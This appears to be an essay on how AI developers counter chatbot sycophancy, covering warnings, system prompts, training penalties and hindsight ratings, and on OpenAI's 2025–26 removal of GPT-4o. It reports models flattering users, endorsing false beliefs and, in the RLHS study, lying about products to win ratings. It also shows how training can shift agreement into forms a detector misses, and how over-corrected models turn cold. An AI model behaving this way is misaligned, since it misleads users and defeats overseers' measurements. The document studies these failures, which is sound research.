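A developer with good reason to override its users' ratings still has to decide how much to change. In April 2025, OpenAI put a new system prompt into ChatGPT late on a Sunday night and began replacing HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, the next day. It could have used gentler or slower methods.

| Means | Time to take effect | What users can still choose | Main weakness |
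| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling users about the behaviour | Hours | Everything they could before | People believe the warning and follow the flattery anyway |
| Settings and personalities | Immediate, once built | The manner they prefer | People at risk may choose flattery |
| New system prompt | Hours | Custom instructions | The model may turn cold |
| Less weight on thumbs ratings | A new training run | Custom instructions | The company also loses useful complaints |
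| Penalty on agreement | A new training run | Custom instructions | The model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses |
| Later or hindsight ratings | Weeks or months, less if simulated | Custom instructions | Many conversations have no clear outcome |
| Holding back a launch | Immediate | Only the current version | Users also miss the improvements |
| Withdrawal | About a day in April 2025 | Only an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same fault |

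The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they take from users, from least to most. But a method that takes little, such as a new weight on ratings, can be the hardest to notice.

### Warnings and settings

A company can leave the model unchanged and tell people how it behaves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people. Each person used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict of their own, and the researchers had told the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified. About a quarter saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

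The plain AI label made no measurable difference. Both explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were still about as sure they were in the right as people who saw no label, and were no more willing to make amends.

Warnings could still have a modest benefit. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and the margins of error for people's certainty that they were right reach 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers suspect that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change, and that people think a general warning applies to somebody else. It might work better to show users the chatbot praising a hopeless plan in the same words it had just used for their own.

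A warning could also make the ratings more informative. People who saw the longest warning rated the replies 0.14 standard deviations lower in quality. If a company showed such a warning during an A/B test, less of the approval would depend on users not knowing about the flattery. But the company shouldn't take the lower ratings as a sign that users were safe from it.

Settings let people change the behaviour for themselves. In its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions and promised to let users "choose from multiple default personalities", as far as this was safe and feasible. Settings are the right way to handle disagreements about how a model should talk, because someone who wants emoji can have them without imposing them on everyone else.

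Letting users choose a chatbot's personality works less well when the choice also changes the content of its answers. A user who picks a warm personality hasn't asked to be told that a bad plan is good, so the company has to test each personality for sycophancy separately. Most people will stay with the default, which the company still has to choose. When researchers let people try three chatbots and pick one, over half picked the sycophantic one.

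### A new system prompt and the risk of coldness

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a model for everyone. OpenAI wrote that its Sunday-night edit was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly", but published no measurements of how well it worked.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such a prompt, including what it can make worse. In September 2026, they tested eight current models in 500 conversations each. Another language model played the user and sent five messages, arguing its case in response to the tested model's replies. A third model then judged the transcript on two separate scales.

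The first scale measured sycophancy, such as abandoning a sound position because the user insisted, or praising work more than it deserved. The second measured what the researchers call calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what the user has shared without exaggerating it, dismissing it or taking over the user's decisions. Suppose a user who believes the earth is flat has just been humiliated for saying so. A model that agrees with the user fails on the first scale, and one that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation fails on the second.

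Each model took the test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt telling it to put accuracy first. The table gives the percentage of conversations each model failed.

| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt | Validation, ordinary prompt | Validation, accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
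| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 25.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 41.8 |

The accuracy prompt sharply reduced sycophancy in every model, but the models also failed to give deserved validation more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to give it in 1 of 110 conversations under the ordinary prompt and in 17 under the accuracy prompt. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the number rose from 6 to 46. The increases for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are small enough to be chance in a sample of 110 conversations. About half of the validation failures under the accuracy prompt were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

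The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. GPT-6 Astra had a sycophancy rate of 8.2% and no validation failures, while Gemini had a sycophancy rate of 24.9% and a validation failure rate of 0.9%. So a developer can avoid most of the coldness if it accepts somewhat more sycophancy. But the researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it would probably do less well elsewhere. A different accuracy prompt explicitly allowed warmth, but it still increased validation failures in two of the four models they tried it on.

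These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two scenarios for every slot in the test and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the one it failed. The coldness figures also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-6 Astra played the user instead of a weaker model, DeepSeek's validation failures rose from 17% to 42% on a smaller set of conversations. The scores show that sycophancy remained common in leading models in late 2026, but not how much it has declined since HH, because GPT-4o wasn't among the eight models tested.

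The timing of the failures may matter most to anyone planning a launch test. Only 6% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came in the model's first reply. A company that checks only first replies, or asks users to choose between two of them, would miss nearly all the rest.

Overcorrection can also come from training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising ("wet blanket") responses. A developer that tracks only sycophancy would see only the improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues call excessive coldness the "paternalism trap", although a cold reply can leave users as free as a warm one. The better objection is that someone who mentions being humiliated deserves an acknowledgment, which doesn't make the reply less accurate.

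### Changing what training rewards

A prompt doesn't change the model's training, but a developer can change it by putting less weight on thumbs ratings. In the earlier invented example, cutting that weight from a half to a fifth nearly halved how often the model endorsed a false belief.

Giving thumbs ratings less weight also weakens a signal that the company uses to learn about wrong answers and broken code. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, even in the post where it blames the signal. A company could reduce the weight of thumbs-up alone, but it would still be penalizing the model whenever users gave a thumbs-down because they disliked being corrected. Less weight also won't remove sycophancy that the model picked up earlier in training.

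Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise change. They require that training must not make the model endorse users' false beliefs more often than it did before. Many possible models would meet that requirement. They look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They prove that there is exactly one such model, and that a developer gets it by training as usual on the corrected reward

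*r(y) − λ × A(y)*

Here *r(y)* is the usual reward for a reply *y*, and *A(y)* is 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Prompts without a false belief keep their usual reward. The size of the penalty is

*λ = (1 ÷ β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)*

or zero if that number is negative. As before, β is the strength of optimisation. *m₁* is the average of *e^(β × r)* over the endorsing replies of the model before this round of training, and *m₀* is the same average over its correcting replies. The penalty cancels whatever advantage endorsement has under the reward. If endorsement has no advantage, training goes ahead unchanged. This is the sense in which it is the smallest correction that works.

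In the earlier example, one in ten endorsing replies was charming and scored +3, the other endorsing replies scored −1, and corrections scored 0. Training at strength 1 raised endorsement from 20% to 37%. Since *m₁* is about 2.34 and *m₀* is 1, the penalty is log 2.34, or about 0.85. With this penalty on endorsing replies, endorsement stays at 20%.

It doesn't fall below 20%, though, so a developer that wants a less sycophantic model than it started with needs a larger penalty. The penalty also takes the same amount off every endorsing reply, so charming endorsements keep their advantage over dull ones. After training, the model is wrong as often as before, but the charming replies have risen from a tenth of its endorsements to about 86%.

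In practice, a developer can't calculate a separate penalty for every prompt, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps the average rate of endorsement from rising. With this penalty, endorsement can still rise on some subjects if it falls on others.

Either version needs a detector for replies that endorse the user's belief. The detector could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that measures the model's internal activity. Detection is complicated because people often imply their views instead of stating them, and a reply can endorse a view by what it leaves out. Someone also has to establish that the belief is false, which is easy if it concerns a date but hard if it concerns a quarrel.

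Training will increase any rewarded behaviour that the detector misses. In another invented case, a model agrees openly with a false belief in 10% of its replies, agrees softly in another 10% and corrects it in 80%. Both kinds of agreement score +1 and corrections score 0, so the right penalty at strength 1 is 1, but the detector recognises only open agreement. After training, open agreement has fallen slightly, to 8.5%, and soft agreement has risen to 23.2%. The developer's dashboard shows an improvement, but total agreement with the false belief has risen from 20% to almost 32%.

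Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their penalty on a model. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a system generated several replies and kept the best. The main reason to want the smallest penalty is that it might preserve more of training's other benefits than a cruder one, but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

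### Asking later, or asking other people

A developer could also keep relying on users' approval but ask for it later, as OpenAI promised to do after the rollback. Of all the changes to training, this one stays closest to users' own judgment, because it replaces a user's early rating with the same user's later one. It is also slow, because the developer may have to wait a month for each rating.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to get ratings informed by hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. They trained small open models to give advice, mostly on shopping. A larger language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. In ordinary training, the simulated customer rated the service right after the conversation. With the hindsight method, the customer decided whether to buy and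 then learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the service.

At the end of a conversation, customers can only rate what they expect to happen, and a chatbot can raise their expectations by lying, even though the lie doesn't improve the product they end up with. Liang and colleagues found that models trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't, while a model trained on ratings given with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

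They then gave 200 real people a shopping task with one of the two chatbots. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate verdicts and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers had learned what they'd bought, the first chatbot's rating was 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The researchers counted returning the product as regret, and the rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Developers who ran an A/B test using only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

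This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but a television is an easy case because the buyer finds out whether it has 8K resolution. A business plan may take two years to fail, for reasons unrelated to the advice. For advice about a quarrel, the developer would have to simulate how the user's friendship turned out, so the "hindsight" would be a language model's guess. Hindsight training also helped only slightly on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where the score went from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

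Another method, from *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), replaces the user's approval with simulated vetoes from the user and from people the user might have forgotten. Given a prompt about a personal dilemma, a model lists the people whom the user's actions might affect and keeps the three most relevant. It writes ten varied replies, then judges whether the user and each of those people could accept each reply. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

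In one example, a busy researcher asks whether it's all right to have an AI write their conference reviews. The model picks the papers' authors, the person in charge of the reviews and the researcher's partner. A reply about prioritising self-care might please the researcher, but the authors would probably veto it.

The method reduced sycophancy in small open models. When users described a conflict in which Reddit had judged them to be in the wrong, the models cleared them 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. When both parties to the same conflict told their side, the models cleared both in 26.6% of cases, down from 62.9%. But the trained model could also be too critical, blaming more users whom Reddit had cleared. Some models also started answering as if they were one of the injured parties and described their own hurt feelings, until the researchers added a round of training to stop it.

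A developer that trains a model to stay neutral, for fear of imposing its own values, still has to choose which values the model conveys. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained a neutral model, which took an explicit position on fewer than 1% of statements about harmful acts. It told a user who had cheated on a girlfriend that their feelings were valid, and didn't mention the cheating. Many people would take that reply as approval.

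The vetoes take a lot of computing because each prompt needs forty judgments, although the researchers could reuse the resulting data to train a larger model. A company that uses this method is overriding users' ratings partly to protect their partners and colleagues, and it should say so. These bystanders are also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulations may reflect stereotypes.

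### Holding back and withdrawing

Delaying an update is a drastic step for the company but disrupts users fairly little, since they keep a model they know. The company can also delay only part of an update. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, so in April 2025 it could have left out the new thumbs reward and kept the work on memory. It would still have had to test the new combination, because several changes together may have caused the sycophancy.

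While a model is delayed, the company can't learn how it performs in wide use, and some faults appear only then. OpenAI's planned trials with volunteers are a compromise between delaying a model and releasing it widely. But if the company doesn't tell users about a delay, they can't object to it.

Withdrawing a model removes its improvements and whatever people had come to like, along with the fault. It also requires a good earlier version to go back to, and GG, the version OpenAI restored, flattered people too. The advantage of withdrawal over a new prompt is that the company already knows how the old model behaves with millions of users, whereas it can check a prompt written overnight only for the problems it thinks of. When the fault is dangerous, it is sensible to use a prompt for the first night and withdraw the model the next day, as OpenAI did.

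### A launch decision in numbers

All the figures in this case are invented. A company gives a new version to 20,000 users for two weeks, while another 20,000 keep the old one. When 10,000 users each make one side-by-side choice, they prefer the new version 54% to 46%. On a given day, 51% of users with the new version return, compared with 50% of those with the old. Three of the eight expert testers object that the new version praises weak work. From the first week to the second, the thumbs-up share of ratings falls from 62% to 58% for the new version and stays at 60% for the old.

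The margin of error is about one point either way, so the lead is not due to chance. The fall in ratings fits the testers' complaint but doesn't prove it, since the novelty may have worn off or the happiest users may have stopped rating. Something like a holiday week can't explain the fall, because it would have affected the old version too.

Two easy checks would help. First, the company breaks the 54% down by subject. In the 60% of choices that concern coding and other practical tasks, users are split 50–50. In the 40% that concern personal advice or the user's own work, they prefer the new version 60 to 40. The whole lead therefore comes from conversations where flattery could have produced it.

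Second, the company shows both versions 100 strong business plans and 100 weak ones. Both praise 90 of the strong plans, but the old version praises 30 of the weak ones and the new version praises 70. If the old version praises a plan, there is a 75% chance that the plan is strong (90 out of 120). With the new version, the chance is only slightly better than even, at 56% (90 out of 160).

| What the company finds | What it should do |
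| --- | --- |
| The lead is spread over all subjects, and weak plans get no extra praise | Launch, and keep watching the ratings |
| The new version is chattier but judges plans as strictly as the old one | Offer it as a personality that users can select |
| The lead comes from personal topics, and praise for weak plans rises from 30% to 70% | Delay, retrain with less weight on thumbs-up, and test again |
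| The same fault turns up after launch, and a new prompt cuts praise for weak plans to 35% without making the model cold | Keep the model and the prompt while retraining |
| After launch, the model encourages people to stop medication, or no prompt fixes the fault | Withdraw it |

The company in this case should delay. How sure it needs to be that the update is flattering depends on how bad it thinks flattery is. Suppose a good update brings 1 unit of benefit per week, a delay would last two weeks, and a flattering update would do *h* units of harm before the company withdrew it. If the chance of flattery is 25%, launching immediately brings an average gain of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 units and an average loss of 0.25 × *h*, so delay is better only if *h* is more than 6. Someone who finds flattery merely annoying would therefore launch, while someone thinking of users with delusions would wait.

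If the two checks raise the chance to 90%, the expected gain is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units, and delay is better if *h* is above about 0.22. After a few days of checking, people who disagree about how harmful flattery is can agree to wait without settling that disagreement.

The company then has to explain itself. OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 is a good model in that it reported evidence on both sides, but readers also needed the figures it left out in order to disagree. In the invented case, the company could write:

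> We are holding back an update that our test users preferred 54 to 46. Slightly more of them also came back each day. The whole lead came from conversations about personal advice or people's own work. In our tests, the new version praised 70 of 100 weak business plans, and the current version praised 30. Three of our eight testers had noticed this. Ratings of the new version fell in the second week, and we don't know why. We think most users would not want praise that means so little, but we haven't asked them yet. We will show these results to a random sample of users, retrain the model in the meantime, and publish what we find next month.

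This statement begins with the evidence against the company's decision and labels its guess about users as a guess. It also gives a date, so that people can complain if nothing happens by then. If the company also feared bad press, it should say so, because users can't judge whether it acted for their sake unless they know all its reasons.

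## Answering users who object: the removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI withdrew the HH update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the loudest users wanted it gone, so the company could expect them to welcome a frank public statement. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, in August 2025 and again in February 2026, was harder because the loudest users wanted to keep the model.

### Removed and restored, August 2025

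On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default. The same day, it began removing several older models, including GPT-4o, and people's existing chats opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Ordinary ChatGPT users got no notice, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protest that followed, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

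Some users who complained had lost a tool they used for work. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and roleplay and found that GPT-5 got in the way of their work. For others, GPT-4o had been more like a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

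The next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it again, but free users could not. Altman promised that if OpenAI ever removed it, "we will give plenty of notice". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment in The Verge's *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (2025), saying that OpenAI would tell people when and how it would remove old models, as it did for developers and large customers.

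Altman also wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on had been a mistake. He said OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", which in some cases would include pushing back on users to ensure they were getting what they "really want".

### Sending sensitive chats to another model

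Paying users who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September, Turley confirmed on X that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a chat about "sensitive and emotional topics". Wu cites both statements but gives no figures for how often ChatGPT switched models.

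The router overrode users much more directly than the withdrawal of HH had. It gave paying users who had picked GPT-4o a different model in the conversations many people had picked it for. If OpenAI did this for the users' own good, it was paternalistic by almost any definition.

The routing may still have been justified for someone in a suicidal crisis, since even Feinberg would allow others to step in when a person is too disturbed to choose freely. But people also have emotional conversations about a dog's death or a bad week at work, and most of them are in no danger. A router that reacts to emotion in general is therefore harder to justify than one that reacts only to signs of a crisis.

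OpenAI also needed to tell users whenever ChatGPT switched them from GPT-4o to another model. Platformer had argued in August that AI companies should give users control, and transparency where they can't give control. Altman had already said that ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. A post on the company's website three weeks earlier is a poor substitute for a notice in the chat, because a person who thinks GPT-4o has suddenly turned cold may draw the wrong conclusion about what they just told it.

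In October 2025, Altman promised to loosen some of the restrictions that OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health.

### Retired, February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered more personality, better creative help and an adjustable tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it, the company said, would let it concentrate on the models most people used. In the same post, OpenAI described plans for an adult version of ChatGPT, based on "treating adults like adults".

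Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, because the service had 800 million weekly users the previous autumn, so the true number was probably higher.

The objectors had a fair complaint about the 0.1% figure. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes a petition whose organisers pointed out that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT had been switching everyone else to GPT-5 unless they switched back by hand. If one daily user in twenty was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen GPT-4o. Someone who used it once a week would also be counted on only one day in seven. Even 2% is a small minority, so OpenAI's argument still holds, but the company had itself taken the option away from most of the people it was counting.

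OpenAI didn't mention safety in the announcement, although it had safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. Families had sued over the model's conversations, and OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 partly on the grounds that it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu also quotes a since-deleted post from November 2025 by an OpenAI employee known as roon, who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. One employee's post doesn't establish the company's motive. But if safety was part of the decision, OpenAI left out the reason users would most have wanted to dispute.

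The campaign has continued since then, but its demands have shrunk. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition from April 2025 to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Only 472 had signed another asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for non-commercial research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise publicly not to delete them. According to QbitAI, OpenAI has not responded.

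The March 2025 version is GG, so the coalition was asking for a model that Altman himself had called too sycophantic.

Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for building its models into other software. These don't include the version people used in ChatGPT in 2025, which OpenAI removed from the API in February 2026. Wu reports that the newest fixed copy dates from November 2024. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove the remaining copies on 14 January 2027.

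### Who protested, and what they asked for

Lai (2026) studied the protest of August 2025 in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, and two researchers read and coded every one.

About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence. One, for instance, came from someone who had built a creative business around GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment, often by naming the chatbot or mourning it. Some posts expressed both, and about a third expressed at least one. Most of the rest were too short or too general to fit any of the study's categories.

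Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Some users saw it that way. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate. The quantitative evidence is more limited. A keyword search found explicit complaints about lost choice in only 72 posts. Of the 31 with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 16 (52%) also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 6 of the other 41 (15%). The rate was also 15% in posts with weaker wording or none.

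The search missed many complaints phrased differently, so 72 is a minimum. But the contrast depends on 16 posts, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to complaining about rights. The 1,482 posts also came from 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. Lai's study is therefore good evidence of what upset the most active protesters, but it doesn't reliably show how many users felt the same.

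Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini labelled 57,419 of them clear enough to classify and sorted those by theme, by the reasons people gave and by what they asked for.

The most common theme, at 15.3%, was OpenAI's handling of the controversy and whether users could trust the company. Experiences with GPT-4o followed at 14.9%. Users' rights and AI governance made up 9.7%, and management of the change, such as notice and replacements, made up 6.7%.

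| What people asked for | Share of the 27,560 posts that made a demand |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure, explanation or responsibility from OpenAI | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to routing and other changes in behaviour | 21% |
| More control over the choice of model | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
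| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Posts could make several demands, so the shares add up to more than 100%. According to Wu's figures, 58% of the posts that made a demand didn't ask for access to the model. People may have seen no need to ask, because every one of these posts carried a hashtag that means "keep 4o". If they really didn't want access, that would be encouraging for OpenAI, because it can explain itself without running GPT-4o forever.

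The sorting may also contain many errors. So far, Wu has published reliability checks only for the reasons, not for the demands in the table. Those checks used a sample of 200 posts and one human coder, and agreement was moderate to good. Wu also studied only people who used the hashtag, so neither study can show what GPT-4o's users in general thought.

### Whether GPT-4o's successors were colder

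Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim in March 2026 with 14 scripted conversations about emotional subjects, such as grief, panic attacks and a romantic attachment to the chatbot. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10, using criteria a clinical psychologist had written.

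| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy are small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at detecting danger but somewhat more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional. The averages also hide a serious failure by GPT-4o. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, its score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

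That result supports OpenAI's concern about GPT-4o, but the empathy scores don't show that the protesters imagined the difference. Keeman and Keeman told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how warm the models are without that instruction. They tested the smallest GPT-5 model through the API, not the models that replaced GPT-4o for most people in ChatGPT, and their GPT-4o may not have been the version people missed. They used no human raters, and the scoring tool belongs to the first author's company. OpenAI accepted in January that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and users can prefer one model's style even when another is equally empathetic.

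### Why GPT-4o is a harder case than HH

HH was a default, so keeping it for the people who liked it would have meant imposing it on those who didn't. By January 2026, GPT-4o was an option that paying users could select, so keeping it available would not have changed anyone else's chats.

Sugden's rule about menus, which didn't settle the choice between HH and GG, clearly favours keeping GPT-4o alongside GPT-5.2. But the rule doesn't account for the company resources the extra option requires. OpenAI has to run an old model and keep it safe, and the staff who do that can't work on something else. That's a legitimate reason to shorten a menu, but it doesn't imply that the people choosing GPT-4o were making a mistake.

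The objectors were also few and cared a great deal, so an average would hide their loss. If 0.1% of users went from complete satisfaction to none, average satisfaction on a 100-point scale would fall by only a tenth of a point, which a company would be unlikely to notice in an A/B test. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the benefit to everyone else outweighed the objectors' loss, but only after finding out how much that loss mattered to them.

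Most people had used HH for less than a week. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, minus a few in August 2025, and was the default for 451 of them. People had learned its quirks, built their work around it and told it about their lives. Their approval was also better informed than a thumbs-up in an A/B test, because many of them had tried GPT-5, had heard the criticism of GPT-4o's flattery and still wanted it. A developer can plausibly say that HH's fans might have changed their minds with more time and information, but that is harder to say about GPT-4o's users, who had both.

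### What users "really want"

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it and better alternatives existed. If those were the real reasons, the retirement was no more paternalistic than a shop's decision to stop selling a tea that few customers buy. If OpenAI's real reason was to protect the remaining users from the model, it was overriding an informed choice by adults and needed a much stronger justification than it had needed for withdrawing HH, the April 2025 update.

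Altman's remark about pushing back shows how easily "treating adults like adults" can turn into its opposite. On a modest reading, the chatbot tells users when they are working against a goal they have stated. If someone who wants to finish a novel has spent the evening seeking praise for chapter one, ChatGPT might ask whether they'd like to start chapter two, which most adults would accept from a friend.

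On a bolder reading, OpenAI infers a deeper wish that the user hasn't expressed and acts on it. The user then can't prove the company wrong, because OpenAI can treat agreement as confirmation and an objection as a sign that the user doesn't know what they really want. The #keep4o protesters had said what they wanted thousands of times. A company that claimed to know better would need evidence about them in particular, such as statements from GPT-4o users that they wanted to stop using it and couldn't.

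In practice, the two readings differ in whether the user can answer back. Someone who pushes back asks "are you sure?" and then accepts the reply. ChatGPT can do this in a conversation, but a company that removes a model, or routes a chat away from it, has made the decision itself, so Altman's remark can't justify either action.

### What OpenAI owed the objectors

Users who object to an override can't veto it. But OpenAI had made promises to these users, which gave it an obligation to them that thumbs-up ratings alone would not have created.

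The clearest promise was "plenty of notice", but these users got 15 days, less time than other users and other models got. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and cited the short notice as one reason. OpenAI would have a weak case in arguing that Altman's comment about watching usage had given everyone notice six months earlier, because the comment gave no date to plan around.

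| What OpenAI removed | Notice |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
| ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o from the API, February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 from ChatGPT, August 2026 | 90 days |
| Remaining versions of GPT-4o from the API, January 2027 | Three months |

Developers got three months' notice in the winter of 2025–26, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in custom chatbots they had built until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than everyone else. By May 2026, OpenAI was giving ChatGPT users 30 or 90 days before it removed other models, perhaps because of the protest.

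OpenAI hasn't always followed even its written rules. It promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It gave three months' notice for the last versions of GPT-4o. Digital Matters noted in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice. A developer on OpenAI's forum started a thread about the shutdown "without required notice".

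Platformer argues that people deserve several months' notice before losing a model, unless it could cause a catastrophe. Three months seems a sensible minimum for a model that people have used for more than a year, since OpenAI has given that much notice for other models. HH was an exception because its removal was urgent and people had barely started using it.

The company also owed users its real reasons, in enough detail to dispute. In January it could have said how many paying users chose GPT-4o in a typical month, what it cost to run and whether safety had played a part. Users who heard only that too few people used the model had nothing to propose. If the company had told them that GPT-4o had missed signs of a crisis, they might still have objected, but they could have asked for better safeguards.

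OpenAI tried to ease the transition by adding warmer styles and controls for enthusiasm to the newer models. But Fortune reports that objectors disliked GPT-5.2 partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. No replacement could be equivalent for them, because OpenAI had deliberately removed what they wanted. A longer transition gives such people time to adjust, and an honest company would tell them that the difference is deliberate.

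OpenAI could have tested the replacement on users who mainly missed GPT-4o's tone. A few thousand of them could have used GPT-4o and a warm GPT-5.2 for a week each, without labels, and then said which they preferred. If most couldn't tell the models apart, the company would have had a good answer to the protest. If most picked GPT-4o, it would have known its replacement wasn't ready.

Continued access is the hardest demand to justify, since a company can't run every old model forever. But some users have a better claim than others. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* says that the model served neurodivergent people as assistive technology, and that American disability law should protect it. Whether or not a court would agree, someone who needs GPT-4o to organise their thoughts loses more than someone who likes its jokes. OpenAI could offer such people a longer extension, as it did for business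 customers. API access doesn't help most of them, which is why another petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asks for a "Legacy Interface" for people who can't code.

Releasing the weights would satisfy the campaigners at little running cost to OpenAI. But anyone could then run the model without the router or any other protection, including for teenagers in a crisis, and OpenAI could never take it back. Promising to keep the weights without publishing them is much less risky. According to QbitAI, Anthropic promised this in November 2025 for all its publicly released models, for as long as the company exists, and it kept its retired Claude Opus 3 available to paying users. Preservation alone doesn't let today's users talk to a model, but it lets a company bring the model back if it changes its mind.

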